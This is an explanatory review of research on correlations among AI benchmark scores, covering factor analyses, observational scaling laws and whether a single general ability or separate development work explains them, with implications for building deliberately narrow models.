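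Ilić and Gignac started with far more models, 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Many entries on such leaderboards are slight variations of the same model, because anyone can download a model, train it a little further and submit the result. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies by comparing scores, names and sizes, which left 591 models.

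All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, well above the average in people. The model that fitted had a general factor, on which all 12 tests loaded, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four group factors matching a standard theory of human intelligence, but that model failed.

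They give two reasons for caution about the comparison with humans. First, many of their tests have hundreds of questions, and longer tests contain less random error, which makes correlations higher. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Second, the tests were more alike than those in a full human battery, since none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Verbal tests given to people correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60, so this similarity probably explains only part of the gap.

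The lowest correlation in their table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. This is strange, because law and ethics correlates at 0.99 with a mixture of marketing, computer security and general facts. The likely reason is that most of the models were bad at the mathematics. The average scores were 33% and 31% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, so much of the difference between models was luck. A low correlation may therefore mean only that a test was too hard for the models that took it.

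The first preprint, in 2023, reported a single general factor that explained 85% of the variance. Part of the fall to 65.6% comes from the statistical model. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component must explain at least 75% of the variance. The general factor in the final version explains less because that version assigns part of what the knowledge and reading tests share to a separate factor and leaves out variance specific to each test. The last rounds of removing near-copies do not seem to be the main cause of the fall, because Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

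### More recent measurements

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the rank correlations between benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on the distances between their scores. In the invented drug-design and virology table, the rank correlation is 0.9 because only models B and C swap places.

The median correlation between two benchmarks in Epoch's data is 0.73. For pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, it is 0.79, and for pairs in different categories it is 0.68. (Epoch's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and swaps the last two figures once.) The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small. If abilities were largely separate, we would expect a coding benchmark to correlate much more strongly with other coding benchmarks than with mathematics benchmarks.

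The individual correlations are imprecise, since some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median across many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, though the pairs are not independent, because the same models appear in many of them.

Epoch also combines benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

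1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steeper curve means that scores rise faster as capability passes that point. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the method can place two models on one scale even if they have never been tested on the same one.

The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks, which makes the high correlations less impressive. The method also assumes a single dimension, so a sensible-looking ranking is weak evidence that there is only one. Epoch warns that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain", and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, repeats this caveat.

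Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. They used the data to determine the number of factors and found that one was enough. It explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. If the benchmarks share only that factor, any two of them should correlate at 0.58 or more.

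In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of factor analysis on 60 models and 44 tasks. They reported eight factors, including general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format often belonged to different factors. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was grouped with graduate-level reasoning, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with comprehension of long documents. Two models with almost the same rating from human users could have quite different scores on the eight factors.

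Kearns used the largest sample, 4,395 models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, and compared their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen because earlier models did worse on them than people did. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93. A task about whether sentences on sport are plausible correlated at 0.11 with one about who is telling the truth.

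| Source | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general, one smaller |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 or 17 | 0.73 (median, ranks) | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | One |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | – | Eight |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 (ranks) | Five |

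In 2026 a Bayesian extension of the Epoch index replaced the single capability with four: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work (long tasks carried out with software), and older question-answering tests. The researchers made the change because they wanted to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the reverse, and a single capability score can't account for both patterns. Four dimensions predicted held-out scores much better than one. But the extended index is designed so that each capability can only raise scores, so the fit can't show whether negative relationships exist.

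### Why the studies disagree

The correlations in these studies are fairly similar, but the number of factors ranges from one to eight. The *ADELE technical blog*, written for a project that rates the demands of AI tests, attributes this variation to changes in the population of models and to sets of benchmarks that lack coverage and diversity. Both affect the number of factors, as do some decisions researchers make after collecting the scores.

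Correlations are higher when the models tested differ widely in ability. In the invented table, drug design and virology correlate at 0.93 across all five models, but at 0.72 without the weakest and the strongest. Epoch's data on METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark in the database covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in strength and may well rank differently from one test to another. Differences in model size also raise correlations. When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters in each model, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

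Near-copies of the same model make a sample look larger than it is. If a leaderboard held a thousand variations on one weak model and a thousand on one strong model, all the benchmarks that separated the two originals would correlate almost perfectly with each other, even though the 2,000 entries would contain little more information than two. Ilić and Gignac's check suggests that near-copies don't explain their result, but Kearns kept every model with complete scores, and the leaderboard's entries came from only 64 architectures.

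An analysis can only find a dimension that its tests measure. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor partly because four of their 27 tasks measure language modelling directly. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so they could not have found it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explains 95% of the variance for 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. That figure largely reflects how alike the tasks are, so it is little evidence of how abilities in general go together.

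Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology that fall outside the usual range of benchmarks. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. One part of the combined score, which requires a model to complete a pattern of shapes shown as an image, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the single factor from the ten standard benchmarks may not extend to visual puzzles. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a similarly weak correlation, 0.04, between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge.

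An analysis can also miss an ability if the models barely differ on it, as in the earlier example where almost every model mastered X. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) treats this problem formally and adds that data on n models can reveal at most n − 1 dimensions. So the number of factors a study finds is better read as a minimum.

Missing scores also make these results less reliable. Developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models or new benchmarks on old ones. If an analyst fills each gap with an average score, benchmarks look alike because they were run on the same generation of models. The four-dimensional index had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations, and at first, repeated runs on the same data produced different dimensions. The index needed two added assumptions, that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases in a model family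 tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently. The older question-answering dimension may also partly reflect timing, since most of the benchmarks that define it have no scores for models released after mid-2024.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a different method. It fills in missing scores by finding a simple pattern in the existing ones, and judges the pattern by how well it predicts scores that the researchers had hidden. A pattern with two dimensions is enough. All the benchmarks count in the same direction on the first dimension, and the second separates them by subject. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds one large component in its own data, and a second that is borderline significant.

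Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Under one common rule, they keep a component if its variance is greater than that of a single benchmark. Under another, called parallel analysis, they keep it if it is larger than the components obtained from random numbers. Maimon and colleagues combined the first rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, which takes many factors when there are 44 varied tasks. They kept eight, which they describe as a compromise rather than the one correct number. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis and kept one factor. Kearns also used it and kept five, partly because even very small factors can be distinguished from chance in a sample of thousands.

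The choice of scale can affect the result as much as the choice of models. When Kearns analysed the raw percentages, one factor explained 72% of the common variance. Kearns then stretched the scale near the top and bottom, reasoning that the last few points on a test are harder to gain. On this new scale, going from 98% to 99% on a four-option test counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. With the same models and tests, the three largest factors then explained 41%, 37% and 14%.

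### One table, three descriptions

Researchers who agree on the models, the tests and the number of factors can still describe the result in different ways. Suppose that two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, two language tests correlate at 0.8, and each mathematics test correlates with each language test at 0.6. Here are three pairs of factors that reproduce these correlations, apart from rounding.

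| Description | Loadings of mathematics tests | Loadings of language tests | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, plus a lean towards one subject | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.84 and −0.32 | 0 |
| Two independent abilities, both used in every test | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.82 | 0 |
| Two related abilities, one for each subject | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.75 |

In the first row, a mathematics test and a language test correlate at about 0.6, which comes from multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results (0.84 × 0.84 − 0.32 × 0.32). The second row gives the same correlation. In the third, the two tests load on different factors, but those factors correlate at 0.75, so the correlation between the tests is 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.89, which is also about 0.6.

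Statisticians call moving from one description to another a rotation, because it amounts to turning the axes of a graph while the points stay where they are. You can't tell from the scores which rotation is right, so researchers usually choose the one that is easiest to interpret. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that allows factors to correlate, as in the third row. Maimon and colleagues assumed uncorrelated factors, as in the second row. Ilić and Gignac's model, which has a general factor and a smaller one, is closest to the first row.

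When a paper reports eight independent skills, the skills are uncorrelated because the method makes them so. Test scores can still correlate strongly through the skills they share, so the result doesn't mean that models good at one test are bad at another half the time. Subject can also still matter when a paper reports one general factor. In the example, the first component explains 75% of the variance and the second 15%. A rule that keeps only components explaining more variance than a single benchmark would discard the second, even though it captures a perfectly regular difference between mathematics and language.

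### What a correlation of 0.7 allows

In most broad sets of benchmarks, the average correlation between scores is between 0.55 and 0.75. Nearly all pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, and similar ones tend to correlate somewhat more strongly. With correlations of this size, how likely is a model to be good at one thing and poor at another?

A correlation of 0.7 means that differences on one benchmark account for about half the variance on another (0.7 squared is 0.49). If scores on both follow a bell curve, a model that does better than 84% of the others on the first benchmark is one standard deviation above average. We would expect it to be 0.7 standard deviations above average on the second, but with considerable spread. About one such model in six would be below average there, so mild specialists should be fairly common.

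Extremely lopsided models should be rare. Among models two standard deviations above average on the first benchmark (roughly the top 2%), only about one in 40 would be below average on the second. A safety strategy that depends on narrow AI needs a model at least this lopsided, and one that is weak at a whole range of tasks, not just one.

However, few of the models that researchers test were built to be specialists. *Frontier Lag* examined which models academic papers evaluate. Of the 12,668 cases in its main analysis, only 11 involved a model specialised in coding, and none involved one trained further for clinical, legal or educational work.

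## Can a few scores predict abilities nobody measured?

If benchmark scores are correlated, a few of them should be enough to estimate the others. This would help anyone worried about a dangerous ability, because testing for it can be slow and expensive, whereas most developers publish scores on ordinary benchmarks. Predicting new scores is also a harder test of the correlations than describing existing ones, since a formula that fits one group of models may fail on another.

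Developers already predict performance with scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. To fit one, they need a family of models that share a design and a training recipe but differ in size, such as Llama 2, which Meta released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most families have only three to five members. A formula fitted to one family also fails for others, because models with better data or a better design perform better for the same amount of computation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids both problems by fitting a law to existing models from many families at once. This observational scaling law uses a model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict how well it will do at a new task.

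### From benchmark scores to a new task

The law starts by turning a model's benchmark scores, B, into a short list of numbers, S, which Ruan and colleagues treat as the model's abilities:

S = γ × (B − average scores)

The weights in γ come from principal component analysis, so S is the model's position on the first few components. Within a family, S rises with the logarithm of the training computation, C:

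S ≈ θ log C + ν

Each family has its own θ, the rate at which it converts computation into ability, and its own starting point, ν. The model's accuracy on the new task, Y, then depends on S alone:

Y ≈ σ(β · S + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1, changing slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle. For the new task, β contains one weight for each number in S, and α is a constant. Both are the same for every model family. The law therefore assumes that two models with the same S will do equally well at the new task, whoever built them and whatever text they learned from.

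Here is a prediction with invented numbers. Suppose the average model scores 40% in mathematics and 50% in general knowledge, and a new model scores 60% in both. It is 0.20 above average in mathematics and 0.10 above in knowledge. Let the weights be 0.8 and 0.6 for the first component, and 0.6 and −0.8 for the second. Then

first component = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.22

second component = 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.04

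Suppose older models' results on a test of how well they plan experiments gave weights of 5 and 10 for the two components and a constant of −1. The new model's total is −1 + 5 × 0.22 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.5, so its predicted accuracy is σ(0.5), or 62%. If ten times the computation adds 0.20 to the first component and 0.05 to the second in this family, the next model would have a total of 2.0 and a predicted accuracy of 88%. A family whose components rose half as fast would need a hundred times the computation to make the same gain.

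The 62% can be calculated without knowing the amount of computation, so the method works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers keep that figure secret. But it does need other models' scores on the planning test, because the weights of 5 and 10 are derived from them. The law can therefore predict an ability that nobody has measured in a particular model only if someone has measured it in other models.

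### Fitting the law to real models

Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. All were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. They didn't rescale the scores first, so benchmarks on which models differ widely count for more. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

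Within families, a straight line relating the first component to the logarithm of computation explained more than 90% of the variance. Such a close fit is easier to get than it sounds, because several families have only three or four models, and a few points that rise steadily will always lie close to some line. Predicting stronger models from weaker ones is a better test. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the other 30. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

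### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The hardest cases for any such law are tasks on which small models do no better than chance and large ones do well. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many of these and called the abilities "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump in scores. Suppose a subtraction problem has a three-digit answer, which counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 13% to 73%. Partial credit for each digit would have shown steady progress. Other researchers suspected that the early studies had tested too few models to see the curve between the low scores and the high ones.

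Ruan and colleagues had enough models to see accuracy follow a smooth sigmoid on four tasks from Wei's list: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. For the arithmetic, they used only models trained with a quarter of the usual computation or less, because many of the others could already do the sums. They also left a school mathematics benchmark out of the inputs. The components predicted the stronger models' accuracy well, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. Training computation was a much worse predictor, and the number of parameters was worse still.

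The coefficients Ruan and colleagues published show how steep these curves are. Their scale expresses each model's strength as the computation a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On that scale, predicted accuracy at three-digit subtraction rises from 10% to 90% as computation grows about sixfold. For word unscrambling, the same rise takes about a 160-fold increase. If successive models in a family are ten times apart on this scale, predicted subtraction accuracy can go from 10% to 96% between one model and the next, which looks like a jump to anyone who sees only that family.

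The law was less accurate on another task from Wei's list, writing words in the phonetic alphabet. It predicted that accuracy would rise but got the curve wrong, perhaps because none of the benchmarks covers anything similar. Forecasts of dangerous abilities could go wrong for the same reason, since those abilities may also have little in common with ordinary benchmarks. And a steep curve is still a practical problem, even if it is smooth and partly due to the scoring rule. All-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for somebody following a laboratory procedure, because they need every step to be right.

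### Agents and prompting

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks to predict scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held back the top tenth of models on each and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. But this tested the predictions on only two models for AgentBench, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and only GPT-4 for AgentBoard. When they held back a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions followed the trend but were somewhat low.

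All three components contribute to the agent predictions, and they are easier to interpret when converted back into benchmark weights. Programming has the largest weight for both collections.

| Benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | −0.42 | 2.28 |

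For a model at 50% on AgentBoard, scoring ten points higher on HumanEval, with the other scores unchanged, raises the predicted AgentBoard score by about 8 points. This is only a correlation, since developers who worked on their models' programming may also have worked on their tool use. The other two weights change so much between the collections that they are not a reliable guide to what agents need.

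The law also predicted how much a model gains from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks it to write out its working before answering. The fitted formulas give a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B about 6% on GSM8K without working and 17% with it. For a model with ten times the computation, the figures are 17% and 61%. The technique therefore helps stronger models more, and an evaluator who tests without it will underestimate them by more than weaker ones.

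### Good predictions don't reveal the cause

Shared machinery would explain these successful predictions, but so would common growth, in which more training raises abilities that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that programming ability, P, and agent ability, Q, use entirely separate machinery, and that each rises with the logarithm of computation:

P = a + b log C

Q = c + d log C

Then Q = c + (d / b)(P − a), so programming predicts agent work perfectly. The sigmoid turns the steady rise in Q into what looks like a jump in accuracy. A successful forecast of that jump could therefore come from shared machinery or from common growth.

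The components predicted better than computation alone. This rules out the simplest version of common growth, in which only computation matters, but not other versions. A developer with cleaner data will get more of both P and Q from the same computation, and that gain will show up in benchmark scores but not in a count of arithmetic operations.

Kearns found one dominant factor in a factor analysis of raw scores from 4,395 models, and argues that it is largely a measure of model size. The thesis is about construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It compares ordinary factor analysis, an observational scaling law and a new model that combines them. The combined model allows for measurement error and assumes that size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The two older methods use no information about size, yet the number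 of parameters accounts for 47% of the variance in the dominant factor and 53% in a typical first component.

Kearns concludes that what both methods identify as an ability is really model size. The figures are also consistent with a milder conclusion, because about half the variance is left over and larger models might have more of a real general ability. The combined model did better on two statistics that penalise unnecessary complexity, but a factor model without size did slightly better on the ordinary measures of fit.

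Kearns withheld one of the 19 puzzle tasks at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models on the withheld task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using components and 1.16 using the combined model. The last two don't differ significantly (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap between them comes from a single task, working out when events could have happened. Using components, the squared error was 10.1 on that task, compared with 0.1 on logical deduction. The models that can do the timing task are mostly the largest ones, so the weaker models' results provided little information for fitting the formula. An evaluator worried about an ability that only the best models have would face the same problem, and the average error would make predictions of that ability look more accurate than they are.

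### Predicting models before they exist

Ruan and colleagues' method works on a new model only after someone has built it and run it through the standard benchmarks. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) designed *Sloth* to predict a large model's scores before anyone trains it. They assume that a few skills determine all the benchmark scores. Each skill equals a constant for the model's family plus an amount that depends on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the combination of the two. The formula for that amount is the same in every family, so one small model is enough to estimate its family's constants and predict the scores of larger models in the family.

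Across 12 benchmarks and 30 model families, the method's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated each benchmark separately, so using shared skills lost little or no useful information. Three skills worked best, and Maia Polo and colleagues named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge also depended heavily on the amount of training text. Training on instructions greatly improved instruction following in every family they plotted, but had no consistent effect on the other two skills.

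This is mildly encouraging for narrow AI because it suggests that developers can change the balance between skills as well as the overall level. But the skill names are the researchers' interpretation, and when they allowed four skills instead of three, the instruction-following skill no longer had a clear meaning. The method also still needs a model from the same family in most cases, and its predictions aren't guaranteed to hold for a model very different from those in the data.

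Later work also finds that abilities grow at different rates. *AI Cartography* (2026) and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) both replace the single scaling curve with several. In *AI Cartography*, the general factor rises strongly with model size, but some factors specific to one benchmark hardly rise at all. A curve that accurately fits average scores can therefore be misleading about a particular ability. The 2025 paper similarly finds that scaling patterns vary by skill, benchmark and model family.

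### Newer models and longer tasks

GPT-4 was the strongest agent in Ruan and colleagues' test, and models are much better now. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 14 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They left out one model at a time and searched 19 ordinary benchmarks for the 100 questions that best tracked the other models' agent scores. They then used the left-out model's answers to those questions to predict its scores on four agent benchmarks. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the predicted and true rankings correlated at 0.81.

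The result was weaker for SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software. The average error was only 2.1 points, but the rankings correlated at just 0.67. Together these figures mean that the models' scores were close together, so even a guess near the average would have had a small error. The test was also fairly easy because, for 11 of the 14 models, the data still contained a closely related model from the same developer, such as Claude Opus 4.5 when the missing model was Opus 4.6. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for a model with a substantially different design or training method.

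SWE-bench Verified tests software repair using only text, yet the questions Song and colleagues selected as its best predictors came largely from visual puzzles and tests on images of web pages. Few of them tested programming. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the programming questions, so these did little to distinguish strong models from weak ones. A question can therefore be a good predictor of performance on a task even if the two have no obvious skill in common.

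*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* covers far more ground, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, agent work and much else. At least 51 of the models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, their two-dimensional method recovered them with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tried to predict 27 models using only models released earlier. With one known score for the new model, the typical error was 9.2 points, and with five it was 4.8. (The second figure flatters the method a little, because it counts the five known scores as predictions with no error.)

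In one experiment, the researchers removed every benchmark in the same category as the one they were predicting. For example, they predicted a mathematics test without using any other mathematics scores. The prediction error did not detectably change. This is strong evidence that success at one kind of task helps predict success at quite different kinds, at least among models built in the usual way. But the error rose when they removed benchmarks that correlated very strongly with the target, whatever their subject.

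The errors also rose when the data contained no other model with a similar pattern of scores. Some models were about 40 times harder to predict than others, and the researchers warn that the method can't reliably predict a model's scores without a similar model in the data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* found the same weakness in an easier problem, estimating a model's total on a benchmark from a sample of that benchmark's own questions. All 11 methods it compared relied on similarity between models, and they did much worse on models stronger than those used to fit them.

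### What would a deliberately narrow model score?

A narrow model is designed to be unlike other models. The nearest examples in Ruan and colleagues' data specialise in programming. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further, mostly on computer code, and StarCoder's developers trained it on code from the start. The three models below took roughly the same amount of computation to train.

| Model | Computation (10²¹ operations) | HumanEval | MMLU | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
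|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 12.8% | 43.8% | 77.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 106 | 33.5% | 31.1% | 60.8% |
| StarCoderBase | 93 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 47.2% |

The two specialists are much better than Llama 2 at programming and much worse at the other tests. Their MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. So developers had already built lopsided models, at least at this small scale. The observational law could accommodate them because the data included enough of them for programming to get its own component.

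There was no such group for most of the distinctions that matter to safety. Suppose a developer removes virology from a model's training text and keeps everything else. If the standard benchmarks contain no virology, the model may score exactly what it would have scored otherwise. Its S, and therefore the prediction for a virology test, would then be the same whether the removal worked perfectly or not at all. More data on ordinary models wouldn't help, because the formula can't represent the difference. In a related result, *Certifiable Evaluation* proves that if performance depends on a certain number of independent dimensions, a set of tests with fewer tasks than dimensions can't give any useful guarantee about tasks outside the set.

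The prediction can still serve as a baseline, but someone has to run the virology test to compare the result with it. If the law predicts that the altered model will score 50% on virology and it scores 25%, the shortfall is far larger than the typical error of about 5 points, which suggests that the removal had an effect.

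## Does one shared ability cause the correlations?

A formula that predicts ordinary models' scores well may fail for a deliberately narrow model, depending on why scores correlate. If a single ability drives every score, nobody can make a model strong at chemistry and weak at virology, because strengthening that ability raises both scores. If scores correlate because developers have worked on everything at once, a developer who left out virology would get a model that was bad at it.

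Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the contingent world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work and the scores rise together.

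The history of AI has examples that look like both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict web text, yet they overtook many specialised programs at language tasks.

In the contingent world, the general factor would largely measure spending, because a company with more money could improve its model in every subject. Epoch concludes that in this world "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Models would therefore keep improving in every subject only while companies could fund the work.

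Developers spend heavily on specialised training material, including simulated workplaces where a model practises the tasks of one industry. Epoch counts this as evidence for the contingent world, since a developer who could improve every ability at once would have less reason to buy such material. But it allows that the practice may also make the model better at other tasks.

The question was still open in August 2026, when Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggested that one deeper factor might be the length of text over which a model can reason coherently, which would limit it at every long task. Epoch also notes that its index used to correlate strongly with METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart,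 so two measures of progress can share the same distortions. The correlation may therefore be less informative than it looks.

A model can also be good at many tasks without having a single ability behind them all. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, imagine engineers designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineers can aim for good average performance across the three sports without supposing that "athletic intelligence" exists. This example doesn't rule out the possibility that today's models do have a single underlying ability.

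### Overlapping parts and mutual help

Psychologists have proposed explanations that lie between the deep and contingent worlds. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute mentions two theories in which the general factor is a pattern in test scores but has no single cause. Godfrey Thomson proposed one in 1916, and Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the other in 2006.

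In Thomson's theory, tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small components. Suppose there are 100 independent components, each test uses 70 of them at random, and a score is the total strength of the components used. Two tests will share about 49 components, so their scores will correlate at 49/70, or 0.7. The first principal component of ten such tests would account for 73% of the variance, although all ten tests would share only about three of the 100 components.

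This theory implies that the more useful tasks a narrow AI has to do, the fewer components of a dangerous task its developer can leave out. If a dangerous task uses 70 components and a useful task uses a different random 70, the dangerous task needs about 21 that the useful one doesn't, and a developer could try to leave those out. With two useful tasks, that number falls to about six, and with three, to about two. Whether two missing components would matter depends on what they are. Losing a little skill at reading tables might make no difference, while losing the facts about a particular virus might make the dangerous task impossible.

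The theory of van der Maas and colleagues is called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, a child who knows more words understands more of what they read, and reading teaches them new words. In a simple version, each of two abilities ends up at its own basic level plus 0.4 times the level of the other. Even if the two basic levels have nothing to do with each other, the final levels correlate at

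(2 × 0.4) / (1 + 0.4²) = 0.69.

Raising the basic level of one ability by 10 points would then raise that ability by about 12 points and the other by about 5.

The four explanations fit similar correlations but differ about what happens when a developer changes something:

| Explanation | Why scores go together | Effect on virology of training that improves only chemistry directly |
|---|---|---|
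| One shared ability | Every task uses it | No such training exists, because whatever improves chemistry improves virology |
| Overlapping components | Tasks have parts in common | Virology improves if the training strengthens shared parts |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Virology improves somewhat |
| Separate work | Developers work on everything | None |

Training experiments are the direct way to choose between explanations for the correlations. Scores from finished models can also help, because researchers can check how much correlation remains after controlling for obvious common causes.

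### Release date and computation as common causes

Newer models are better at nearly everything. According to Epoch AI, the index score of the best models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A steady rise like this can make unrelated skills look related. Suppose that skill at programming and skill at law are unrelated, except that each correlates at 0.9 with a model's release date. The two skills would then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is higher than the average correlation in any of the studies of benchmark scores described earlier.

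A researcher who knows the release dates can work backwards. If programming and law actually correlated at 0.90, the correlation left after allowing for date would be

(0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.47.

Release date is a proxy for more computation, better data and better methods. Any of these can produce the same effect, and so can a model's size, which accounted for about half the variance in the general factor that Kearns found.

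Krakauer measured how much of the pattern depends on release date. The data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five main tests: exam questions in many subjects, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and difficult science questions. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. Date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in school mathematics scores and 72% in science scores.

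With the time trend removed, the first component still explained 77% of the variance. All ten correlations between tests remained positive, averaging 0.71. (Before the adjustment, the average must have been about 0.87, given the size of the first component.) In a set of four tests and 22 models, the share similarly fell from 93% to 81%. So a model that is unusually good at one test for its date tends to be unusually good at the others.

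This is evidence against the correlations coming only from steady progress, but 77% doesn't measure how strong a shared ability is. The adjustment may remove too much, because if one shared ability has grown steadily, removing the time trend also removes most of that growth. It may also remove too little. Developers often release a large and a small version of a model on the same day, and the large one usually does better at everything. Adjusting for date leaves that difference in the scores.

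### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer also asks whether the general factor has changed over time, using four of the tests and comparing models of the same generation.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

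Krakauer's explanation is that all developers at first used the same method, building larger models and training them on more text, and then began to specialise. The newest group includes the first reasoning models. If Krakauer is right, this favours the contingent world, because developers in the deep world couldn't specialise.

The newest group's 64% comes from only four models, too few to support any conclusion. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see how large the first component would be by chance. With seven models and four tests, its share was 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. The 64% is therefore hard to distinguish from what four unrelated tests would give.

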